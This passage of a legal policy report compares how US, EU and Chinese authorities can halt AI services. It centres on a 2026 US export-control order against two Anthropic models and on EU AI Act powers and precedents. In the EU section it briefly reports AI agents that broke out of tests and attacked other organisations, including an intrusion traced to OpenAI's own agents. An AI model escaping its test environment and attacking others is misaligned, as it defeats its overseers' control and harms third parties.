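The other provision, section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, concerns new technologies that are essential to national security. The President must work with several departments to identify them, through a process that includes a period for public comment, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The Commerce Secretary then controls the technologies identified. In the version on LegalFix, a legal reference site, the Secretary can use "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. Read literally, the section requires the President to identify a technology before Commerce sends the letter. Commerce could reply that interim controls would be useless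 in an emergency if they had to wait for months of public comment.

In a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. They also asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. They requested answers by 26 June.

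### Does using a model count as an export?

BIS can require a licence only for an export or a similar transfer. If Anthropic had sent a copy of the model's weights to a laboratory in Paris, that would plainly have been an export. But a user in Paris who types a question receives only an answer, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

Commerce relied on the "deemed export" concept for foreigners inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. *Harvard Law Review* doubts that a chatbot's users receive a release, since they never see its weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it reveals nothing about how the technology works. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

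Commerce could respond that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule still excludes object code (the version of a program that a computer runs), even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to source code, so a slow and uncertain way of copying has not previously counted as a release.

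Rozenshtein offers a theory that avoids this problem. The regulations count information needed to develop or use controlled goods as technology, and those goods can include tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool could therefore itself be an export. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, even for harmless uses such as help with an essay. To justify that on Rozenshtein's theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards let too many dangerous answers through, which is what the two sides disagree about.

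Commerce's case is strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights directly. For ordinary users, *Harvard Law Review* has the better argument, although no court has decided the question. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Many members evidently thought existing law did not clearly cover such use.

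### How the order did on the five checks

| Check | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice with reasons | The letter named the models and the laws, but no facts, and took effect at once | Partly met |
| Hearing | Calls before the order and talks after it, but no formal hearing | Partly met |
| Publication | Commerce published neither the order nor its evidence, though Bloomberg obtained the letter | Not met |
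| Judicial review | The law closes the ordinary route, and no court ruled | Mostly unavailable |
| Compensation | The export rules used provide no payment | Not met |

The calls before the order partly served as a hearing, because Anthropic learned what officials wanted and had a chance to object. A Chinese operator might not get either on the emergency route. But a company can hardly rebut evidence it has not seen, and the people listening to Anthropic's objections were the ones pressing it to withdraw the model. Officials had spent much of a day on the matter, so writing a page of unclassified reasons would have delayed the order very little.

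Other departments did not have to approve the letter, as Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way before it sends an is-informed letter. BIS can therefore require a licence with less consultation than it needs to grant one. Kessler denied that the order came from a telephone call and said it was based on the government's own assessment of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that this work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and mentioned CAISI.

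### What a court could still examine

The Export Control Reform Act exempts nearly all decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on rule-making, hearings and court review (section 4821 in the U.S. Code). Anthropic therefore could not have used the ordinary claim that an agency acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence. In 1991 ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, concluded that a similar exemption in an earlier export law made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". The American exemption is close to the finality clause in China's Data Security Law, but it leaves a few claims open.

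Anthropic could have appealed within the Commerce Department. Under BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, a company has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS. He can refuse a hearing, and the order stays in force unless he agrees to suspend it. He must decide within "a reasonable time", with no fixed deadline, and give written reasons. Kessler, the under secretary, would have had to decide whether his superior, Lutnick, had made a mistake.

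In court, a company can still claim that an official acted *ultra vires*, or beyond their legal powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022), writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The Commerce Department had barred American exports to a Chinese spinning mill because of forced labour. The mill argued that the Act's instructions for the export blacklist mention weapons and terrorism but not human rights. The court ruled that the mill would probably lose, because it had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a clear, specific and mandatory prohibition in the statute. An ordinary misreading of the law was not enough. The judges also deferred to the government on national security.

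Anthropic would have faced the same obstacles. The mill lost partly because the Act lets the Commerce Secretary take "any other action" that is needed to carry it out and not otherwise prohibited by law, and Lutnick could have relied on that clause too. The limit to military intelligence in a few countries appears in a regulation, and the court doubted that a company can bring an ultra vires claim when an agency breaches its own regulations. The missing identification process is a better argument because Congress put that step in the statute. The dispute over exports would help less, because a judge could agree with *Harvard Law Review* that using a chatbot is not an export and still uphold the order on the ground that Commerce's mistake was not obvious enough. The court in the mill's case also gave no weight to a bill that Congress had not yet enacted, so the Remote Access Security Act would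 have helped little.

Constitutional claims probably also survive the exemption, as they survived a similar bar in the *Ralls* wind-farm case. Anthropic could have argued that due process entitled it to see the unclassified evidence and reply, but winning that argument might not have brought its models back online. It could also have claimed that the government was punishing its speech, but Lutnick's letter contained none of the angry language that had helped Anthropic against the Pentagon.

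### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

A customer sued over the order, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic was negotiating with the officials who could lift the order, had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts.

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, had built its software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have excluded them even if Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because AI was advancing too fast for the company to regain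 lost ground.

Legion argued that no statute authorised the order. It cited the major questions doctrine, which had featured in the tariff decision four months earlier, and the protection for informational materials in IEEPA, a sanctions law. The doctrine was the more promising argument because a power to withdraw leading AI models worldwide is economically important and Congress has never clearly granted it. The protection would have been less useful because Lutnick had relied on a different statute, which does not contain it.

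The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), dated 31 July. One of them, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Because Legion dropped the case, the government can send a similar letter to another developer without a court having ruled on the first. Courts struggle to review a short halt followed by a settlement because the dispute ends before a judge can decide it.

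### Proposals for a reviewable power to halt AI

Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to create an independent agency to review AI security. It would examine the most advanced models for 30 days before release. If a serious threat appeared later, it would conduct a 72-hour emergency review and could then issue a temporary order. An independent body would check the evidence, and the agency would have to publish or file a written determination within 30 days. An order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and the company could go to court. For a minor weakness, the agency could require only a repair and closer monitoring, leaving the model online.

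Critics object that AI companies would come to control such an agency, or that whoever held power would use it politically. Rasser replies that the June order already depended on a private report from one company's chief executive to a cabinet secretary. He would give the agency's leaders fixed terms, fund the agency from the federal budget instead of industry fees, and make it publish unclassified findings. These rules would make interference harder to hide, though a president could still appoint loyal leaders as the terms expired.

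Another objection is that nobody can properly test an advanced model in 72 hours. Rasser answers that officials would only have to check one reported weakness against tests they had already done. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year.

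A 72-hour review could also be too slow. If a model were helping attackers cause $1 million of damage an hour, as in the earlier example, they would cause $72 million of damage before the review ended. For active attacks, Congress would do better to let officials act first and require the review immediately afterwards, much as the AI Kill Switch Act would. Judging by the public evidence, the June case was less urgent, because neither side had described an attack in progress.

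The Atlantic Council proposal would let BIS suspend a public model only after CAISI found in writing that the model was causing broad, ongoing harm. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Officials might reasonably object to waiting until harm is under way. The proposal warns that companies may stop telling CAISI about weaknesses if their reports can lead to a shutdown, and suggests that reviews should not depend on what companies volunteer.

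Under Maldonado's proposal, the company would receive written notice, the details of the weakness and a fixed period to repair it, as software companies already do when someone finds a flaw in their products. Officials would escalate only if the repair failed. They would also have to show that the same ability was not already available in foreign models or in open-weight models, which anyone can download and no government can recall. This requirement would prevent pointless halts, but officials might spend days comparing models while attackers exploited the weakness.

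The 30-day limits in the first two proposals would not have shortened the June halt, which lasted 18 days. Rasser's agency could have kept the models offline for all 18 days and delivered its written determination after they were back online. The requirements that apply earlier would have made more difference. Under the Atlantic Council's plan, Lutnick would have needed a written finding before he acted, and Congress would have seen it by 14 June.

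### The response from Congress and the Commerce Department

At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on releasing advanced models, but he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". For now, he pointed to an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly avoided a licensing system.

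When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. After June, developers may not regard the arrangement as entirely voluntary. Lutnick had already announced on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Still, no law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

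Members of both parties criticised BIS at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly made policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. BIS had requested $301 million, up from $122 million.

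As drafted, the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the export-control route open, so an official could still avoid the new law's deadlines and reports by sending an is-informed letter. The bill was still in committee in late November.

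## What must the European Union and its member states do before they halt an AI service?

European officials must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before they order its AI service off the market. In an emergency, they can halt the service first and hear from the company afterwards. The EU's AI Act of 2024 expressly provides for withdrawing a model, whereas the American officials who acted against Anthropic in June 2026 used export controls, which were not written for that purpose. No public halt order under the AI Act was known by early December 2026, so the best evidence of how a European halt works comes from three orders under other laws.

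### Who can order what under the AI Act

The AI Act treats AI models separately from AI systems, which are the products people use, such as chatbots. Who can order a halt depends on whether the target is a model or a system, and on who built it.

| Target | Who acts | Trigger | What officials can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most AI systems, including those built on another company's model | A national authority, under Art. 79 | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a breach of the Act | Correction, withdrawal or recall, then a national ban if the company does too little |
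| A system built on its maker's own model, or part of a very large online platform | The AI Office, under Arts. 75 to 75d | A breach of the Act | Correction, withdrawal, recall or making the product inoperable |
| A general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task | The European Commission, under Art. 93 | "Where necessary and appropriate" | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes the product out of use, so a recall comes closest to a full halt.

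Each member state has market surveillance authorities, the regulators that take unsafe toys and machines off the market. The European Commission's online edition of *Article 79* sets out their procedure for AI. An authority with good reason to think a system is risky must first evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority imposes a provisional ban in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's prohibitions, and the ban applies in the meantime.

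National authorities so far have few rules to enforce this way. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. An authority that finds a hiring system unreliable today may therefore find no breach. The Act's outright prohibitions are more useful to authorities. The newest has applied since 2 December and covers apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). These apps could well be the first products authorities ban under the Act.

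The July regulation also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, sole power to enforce the Act against most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. These include ChatGPT, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its model. A national authority that thinks ChatGPT breaks the Act must send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. This wait could delay a halt far longer than a hearing would. The Office can also act on its own initiative. Before it restricts a system in a country, it must notify that country's authority but does not need its consent.

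A company that disobeys the AI Office can face periodic payments of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. For the company in the earlier example, with revenue of $480,000 a day, that is at most $24,000 a day, much less than it would lose by switching off. The separate fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover give it a stronger reason to comply.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Act allows a fine for ignoring the request, so Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats Article 93 as a power to require action, with recall as the most extreme measure.

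Under Article 93, the Commission can request safety measures only if it has evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern about a risk across the EU. The clause on withdrawal and recall contains no such condition, so a literal reading would require less evidence for the harshest measures than for safety measures. A court would probably reject that reading, because if the Commission could not justify a safety filter, it would struggle to show that a recall was proportionate.

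### The right to a hearing

The company's procedural rights come from Article 18 of a 2019 regulation on product checks. The AI Act applies that article to orders from national authorities and the AI Office, and extends it to providers of general-purpose models through a provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Under the consolidated text published by the European Union (2024), officials must give the company at least ten working days to be heard before they issue an order. They must then state the exact grounds for the order, send it to the company without delay, and explain how and by when the company can challenge it.

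If officials wrote to a company on Monday 2 March 2026, the date in the Chinese example, the company's ten working days would end on 16 March. Officials could sign the order the next day, 15 days after their letter. The Chinese penalty route would take between nine and 16 days from the same notice, so on paper the two ordinary procedures take about the same time. A European company could then get up to 15 more working days, or about three weeks, to comply.

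Officials can skip the prior hearing if health, safety or another public interest protected by the relevant law makes the matter too urgent. They must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. Article 18 sets no deadline in days for either step, and the authority reviews its own decision. The American AI Kill Switch bill is stricter because it sets a five-day deadline for reconsideration. However, the European exception covers only the hearing. Officials must give exact grounds even in an emergency, so a letter like the one Anthropic received in June would probably breach Article 18.

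The AI Office must do more to declare that a company has broken the Act. It must send the company its preliminary findings, explain the measures it is considering and give access to its file, apart from confidential and internal documents. It must then publish the main content of its decision and the company's name. But the July regulation's preamble expressly lets the Office also use the ordinary product-safety measures, which include immediate withdrawal. In an emergency, the Office could probably order a withdrawal first and begin the longer procedure later.

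The Office can also accept a company's promises and make them binding. It must publish its decision to do so, and can reopen the case only if the facts change materially, the company breaks its promises, or the decision relied on incomplete or false information from the company. Anthropic's promises to the US Commerce Department in June had no comparable legal framework.

### Whether the powers reach a data centre

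The AI Act regulates selling and using AI (Article 1, in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory). It does not regulate data centres as such. If the Commission recalled a model, the provider would have to stop offering it in Europe, but the chips could immediately start running something else.

Some of the product-safety powers come closer to reaching the computers themselves. National authorities can require internet companies to restrict access to a website if nothing else would remove a serious risk, and a cloud provider hosting a dangerous service might receive such an instruction. The AI Office can seal business premises, but only for as long as an inspection requires. Neither power would justify switching off a whole building with other tenants in it.

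Officials would have to use other laws to halt a data centre. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive of 2022, national authorities can give binding instructions to large cloud and data-centre companies. If the instructions fail, the authorities can temporarily suspend a company's authorisation, but this achieves little if the data centre doesn't need authorisation to operate. Data protection regulators can ban the processing of personal data, and police can act under national law. A European official facing an attack from a data centre could therefore have as much trouble as an American one in finding a law that covers the building.

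The AI Act would be even less useful against a server abroad. If an unreleased model running in Texas attacked European hospitals, withdrawing it from the European market would not stop the attack.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned security and monitoring, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. On 11 September a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026,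 *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes this as an investigation and notes that lawyers dispute the Act's reach, some arguing that it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official conceded that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market.

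Under the official's position, the Commission can deal with escaped agents, but the Act would not support a preventive halt while a model was still in a sealed test. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

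### Charter rights and proportionality

Every EU halt order must also respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since 2009. Article 41 gives everyone the right to good administration by EU bodies, including a hearing before an adverse individual decision, access to the file and written reasons. National authorities applying EU law owe companies similar rights under general legal principles. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before an independent court, so EU lawmakers could not easily copy the finality clause in China's Data Security Law.

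Three other rights protect what the company does: the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16), the right to property (Article 17) and freedom of expression (Article 11). Article 11 includes the freedom to receive information, so a European court would have less need than an American one to decide whether a chatbot's answers are the company's own speech.

Article 52 lets officials limit all three rights if the limit has a legal basis, leaves the core of the right intact and is proportionate. Judges usually ask whether the measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the harm it causes is excessive compared with the benefit. Suppose one customer uses 500 of an operator's 10,000 chips to attack hospitals. Stopping all 10,000 would achieve the aim, but if engineers could isolate that customer in time, it would be disproportionate because the milder measure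 would work as well.

For example, lawmakers tried to pass this test when they banned apps that create sexual images. They limited the ban to realistic images of identifiable people, exempted images made with consent, and required only reasonable safeguards from companies whose systems serve other purposes. These limits make the ban harder to enforce than a ban on every image generator, but much easier to defend.

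### Annulment and interim relief

A company normally has two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul a Commission order. The judges can annul the order if the Commission lacked the power to issue it, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or used its power for an improper purpose. A company that did not get a hearing must usually show that one might have changed the result. A provider could face an argument that a "request" under Article 93 is not a decision it can challenge, although the threat of a fine suggests that it is.

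Customers have more difficulty challenging an order in court. Unless the Commission addressed the order to them, they must normally show that it affects them directly and individually, in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. A hospital that was one of thousands of users would probably fail this test. Chinese law, by contrast, lets anyone with an interest in a decision sue, at least on paper.

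As in China and the United States, suing does not suspend the order. The president of the General Court can suspend it if the company has a plausible case, faces serious and irreparable harm before judgment, and has an interest in suspension that outweighs the opposing interests. In a very urgent case, the president can do so before the Commission has replied.

Here too, lost revenue rarely counts as irreparable harm. A company must usually show that the halt threatens its survival or would make it permanently lose an important market position. A small AI company with one product might be able to show this, but OpenAI probably could not. The rule is harsh because companies seldom win the damages that are supposed to make interim relief unnecessary.

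A company challenges a national authority's order in that country's courts. The courts can suspend the order and can ask the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, how to interpret EU law. An answer usually takes more than a year.

### Damages for the 18-day halt

To win damages from the EU, a company must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it, actual loss, and a direct causal link between the breach and the loss. Where officials have discretion, the breach is serious enough only if they manifestly and gravely disregarded its limits. A reasonable misjudgement of technical evidence under pressure would probably not qualify. Similar conditions apply to claims against member states that break EU law, though national law can be more generous to claimants.

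The causal link can be difficult to prove, as the delivery company UPS found. In 2013 the Commission blocked UPS's purchase of a rival, TNT, without showing UPS the final version of an economic model the Commission had used against the deal. The courts annulled the decision, and UPS claimed about €1.7 billion in damages. In 2022 the General Court agreed that withholding the model was a serious breach but awarded nothing, because UPS had not proved that the breach caused its losses.

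Suppose the AI Office unlawfully halted a European service running on the 10,000 chips for 18 days. EU law can compensate lost profit, so a fully successful claim would be worth $8.64 million, compared with $2.7 million in China. If the only fault was a missing hearing and the evidence justified the halt anyway, the company would probably receive nothing. If a hearing would have shown that one customer with 500 chips was responsible, a lawful order would have cost the company $432,000. The company could then claim the remaining $8.208 million if the mistake was serious enough.

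Operators are even less likely to be compensated when the halt was lawful. In 2003 the Court of Justice accepted that owners of fish farms had no right under EU law to payment for stock destroyed to control disease. A court could well apply the same reasoning to an AI service halted during an attack. Some countries' own laws are more generous. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled in 1938 that the state must compensate a dairy company after a law banned its cream substitute, because one business should not bear an exceptional burden for everyone. The operator of a French data centre halted to save electricity could use that argument, but would have much less chance if the centre was halted because it was running a cyberattack.

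### The ban on RT France in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 1 March the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, banned several Russian state-controlled media outlets, including the television channel RT France. The ban took effect on 2 March and required satellite, cable and internet companies to stop carrying the channel. The Council gave RT France no hearing beforehand.

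RT France sued on 8 March. The president of the General Court refused on 30 March to suspend the ban, and fifteen judges upheld it on 27 July after an expedited case. They accepted that the Council could skip a prior hearing in such exceptional and urgent circumstances, and added that a hearing would not have changed the result. They also found the limit on free expression proportionate, partly because the ban was temporary and left RT France free to do other work, such as research and interviews.

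The EU banned RT France six days after Russia invaded Ukraine, even though the Charter of Fundamental Rights normally requires a hearing and the ban needed the member states' unanimous support. The Council could use the same sanctions procedure against a hostile state's AI service. However, a court might not correct a wrongful ban quickly. The judges upheld the ban on RT France, but if they had found it unlawful, the channel would already have been off the air for nearly five months. The Council also extended the "temporary" ban repeatedly, and RT France closed in 2023 after the French authorities froze its accounts under later sanctions.

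### France's block on TikTok in New Caledonia

In May 2024, riots over a change to the voting rules broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. Prime Minister Gabriel Attal ordered a block on TikTok on 14 May, the day after the violence escalated. TikTok complained that the authorities had not first asked it to remove any content. New Caledonia lies outside the EU, so the case tested French law rather than the AI Act or the Charter.

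Civil liberties groups and individual users asked the Conseil d'État to lift the block. On 23 May its urgent-applications judge refused, because they had not shown that the block harmed them seriously enough to need an immediate ruling. People in the territory could still use other social networks and read the press. The government lifted the block on 29 May, about two weeks after it began.

On 1 April 2025 the Conseil d'État ruled that the block had been unlawful. It accepted that a prime minister can interrupt a social network in exceptional circumstances, even without a specific statute, if the events are particularly serious and no milder technical measure is immediately available. But the interruption may last only as long as officials need to find and introduce a milder measure. Attal had blocked the whole service for as long as the disorder continued, whether or not a milder measure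 was available.

The ruling came ten months after TikTok was back online, too late to restore the two weeks of access its users had lost. It still matters for future halts because officials now know that they must set a time limit and look for a narrower measure. The urgent application was the real chance to correct this halt in time, but it failed because the judge assessed the applicants' immediate harm without deciding whether the order was lawful. An AI company could lose an early application for the same reason.

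### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on that data and did not check users' ages. The Garante's president issued the order alone under an emergency procedure and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done in response.

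The order concerned only data, but OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing data, so it blocked Italian users. As with Anthropic in 2026, the halt was broader than the order's wording. On 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions, including clearer notices, a way to object to the use of data for training and an age check. OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on 28 April, after four weeks.

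Negotiation ended this halt faster than a full court case would have. Because the conditions were published, OpenAI knew exactly what to fix and outsiders could judge whether the demands were reasonable. But OpenAI was losing its Italian users while it negotiated, which gave it a strong reason to accept conditions it might otherwise have contested.

The courts became involved long after the four-week halt, which OpenAI had ended by changing its service. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome suspended that decision in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026, nearly three years after the original order.

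The Garante could move so quickly partly because OpenAI had no European headquarters in 2023, which left every national data regulator free to act. OpenAI has since made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, so the Irish regulator now normally leads. Another country's regulator can still impose an urgent ban within its own territory for up to three months.

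## Are orders with fewer checks faster, and are they more often arbitrary or political?

In the seven orders compared below, Chinese, American and European officials who had decided to act usually got what they wanted within about two days. The fastest order was American. Weak checks appear to matter more afterwards, because they make it hard to find out whether officials had a good reason for the order and to undo it if they did not.

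### Seven orders compared

The table measures time from the event that prompted each order. For the Chinese cryptocurrency mines, this is the State Council committee's call for a crackdown on 21 May 2021, and for ChatGPT in Italy, it is the fault that exposed users' data. For the two Anthropic models, it is Amazon's warning about their safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on the night of Thursday 11 June and that users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. the next day. Independent review means a court ruling on the order, even a preliminary one.

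| Order | Trigger to order | Order to effect | Order to first independent review | Reasons published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines in a Xinjiang industrial park, 2021 | 19 days | Hours | None known | None known |
| Mines in Sichuan, 2021 | 28 days | Up to 2 days | None known | No, but a leaked copy cited two meetings |
| WeChat, United States, 2020 | No single trigger | 45 days planned, never took effect | 44 days | Yes |
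| RT France, EU, 2022 | 5 days | 1 day | 29 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | 10 days | About 1 day | None of the halt itself | Yes |
| TikTok, New Caledonia, 2024 | 1 day | About 1 day | 9 days | Briefly |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States, 2026 | Less than 1 day | Under 5 hours | None | No |

The two Chinese orders came slowest after their trigger, but Chinese officials were carrying out a new economic policy against mines that local governments had tolerated for years. The American officials were responding to what they believed was a security flaw in a product that was three days old. The difference in speed therefore does not show that Chinese officials are slow in an emergency.

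Seven cases are too few to rank countries, and they are not a random sample. They include only orders that became public, so they leave out any Chinese cloud company that shut down computing after a telephone call from an official. No official held a formal hearing before issuing any of the seven orders, so the table cannot show how long a hearing takes. It would also omit a case in which a regulator spent two months hearing a company and then decided not to halt it.

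The result also depends on which event is treated as the trigger. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign organisation's access to the company's Mythos model. Measured from that threat, the American order took about two weeks instead of less than a day.

### Where the time went

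A court stopped only one of the seven orders, the WeChat ban, before it took effect. President Trump announced the ban 45 days ahead, which gave the app's users time to sue and win. The sanctions law he used did not require this notice.

Officials in Sichuan probably hesitated for four weeks because the mines bought local hydropower and most had local approval. Courts had nothing to do with the delay. The two days in the table are only the deadline the province set. More power to issue orders would not have helped officials find the miners who hid.

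In an attack, missing information can cause more delay than either hesitation or the law. OpenAI, for example, needed four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents.

American officials also lost time in June because Anthropic did not obey an informal instruction. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic kept them running until the formal letter arrived, more than four hours after the call. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, relaying a Politico report, describes three calls that day between officials and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Officials said they were first told that he was at a wellness retreat. The company called this "absolutely false".

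A Chinese operator would probably have obeyed the official's first call, which could save several hours. The company would comply quickly because it fears later punishment, and it would do so even if the written law required a hearing for every halt.

Getting a halt through the courts can take far longer. In April 2026 the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's AI company xAI over the gas turbines that power one of its data centres. It wants a federal judge in Mississippi to stop the turbines until they have air-pollution permits. By 30 October, 199 days later, the judge had rejected two attempts to dismiss the case but had not decided whether to halt the turbines, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The legal process clearly caused this delay, although the judge would surely have moved faster if there had been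 an immediate risk of explosion.

### Why Chinese regulators wait and then strike hard

Measuring an order's speed from the event that triggered it leaves out the years when officials did nothing. Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, argues that Chinese regulators tolerated the problems of online platforms for too long and then punished them too suddenly. She attributes both the delay and the suddenness to the concentration of power at the top.

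China's top leaders are generalists who depend on specialised regulators for information. While the leaders promote an industry, regulators avoid strict enforcement and are slow to report problems. Companies lobby for lenient treatment and exploit gaps between agencies. Ant, a financial company affiliated with the online retailer Alibaba, for example, described itself as a technology company to avoid banking rules. Censorship keeps customers and workers from complaining loudly, so the leaders may learn of a problem only when it threatens social stability. They then mobilise every agency at once. Officials have a reason to go too far, because strict enforcement expands their power and courts rarely restrain them.

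In October 2020 Ant's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulation. The leadership made Ant cancel the sale of its shares 48 hours before trading was due to start. Over the following year, the antitrust regulator fined Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan a total of $3.3 billion.

By 2024, regulators were easing up and had taken a lax approach to AI, as Zhang explained in *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview in The Strategist. She warned that this "could sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow".

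If Zhang is right, officials may be able to close a data centre in an afternoon but learn of the danger weeks late. She gives the example of Wuhan, where local officials ignored or suppressed doctors' warnings about COVID-19 for weeks before the national government imposed drastic lockdowns. The hearing on China's penalty route can delay a shutdown by 16 days, but county officials who hid a dangerous AI system to protect tax revenue could easily delay it for longer.

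Zhang's account is limited as a prediction about AI because she developed it mainly from one crackdown on consumer platforms. She also acknowledges that American regulators left large technology companies alone for years before suing them. She expects American caution about AI rules to discourage strict rules in China, which does not want to fall behind. Yeo, reviewing Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024), doubts this because the CAC already controls online content strictly and intervenes in how companies are run. Yeo leaves open whether AI companies will go through the same cycle as the platforms.

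### Enforcement by campaign

Chinese agencies often enforce rules through campaigns, such as the mining closures, in which senior officials order a burst of inspections and penalties against one problem.

In *Clean Air at What Cost?*, the political scientist Denise van der Kamp argues that Chinese authorities have closed factories regardless of whether they met pollution standards, because senior officials can check a closure much more easily than they can monitor a factory's emissions. The same would apply to computing. An inspector from Beijing can see at once that a data centre has shut down, but needs engineers and access to its logs to confirm that it has cut off one dangerous customer. Local officials who fear the inspector therefore have a reason to close the whole data centre.

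Campaigns help the central government overcome local officials who protect polluters or miners. The legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij found that earlier campaigns against pollution strengthened enforcement in the short term but were hard to sustain. The partial return of Bitcoin mining after the summer of 2021 may fit that finding.

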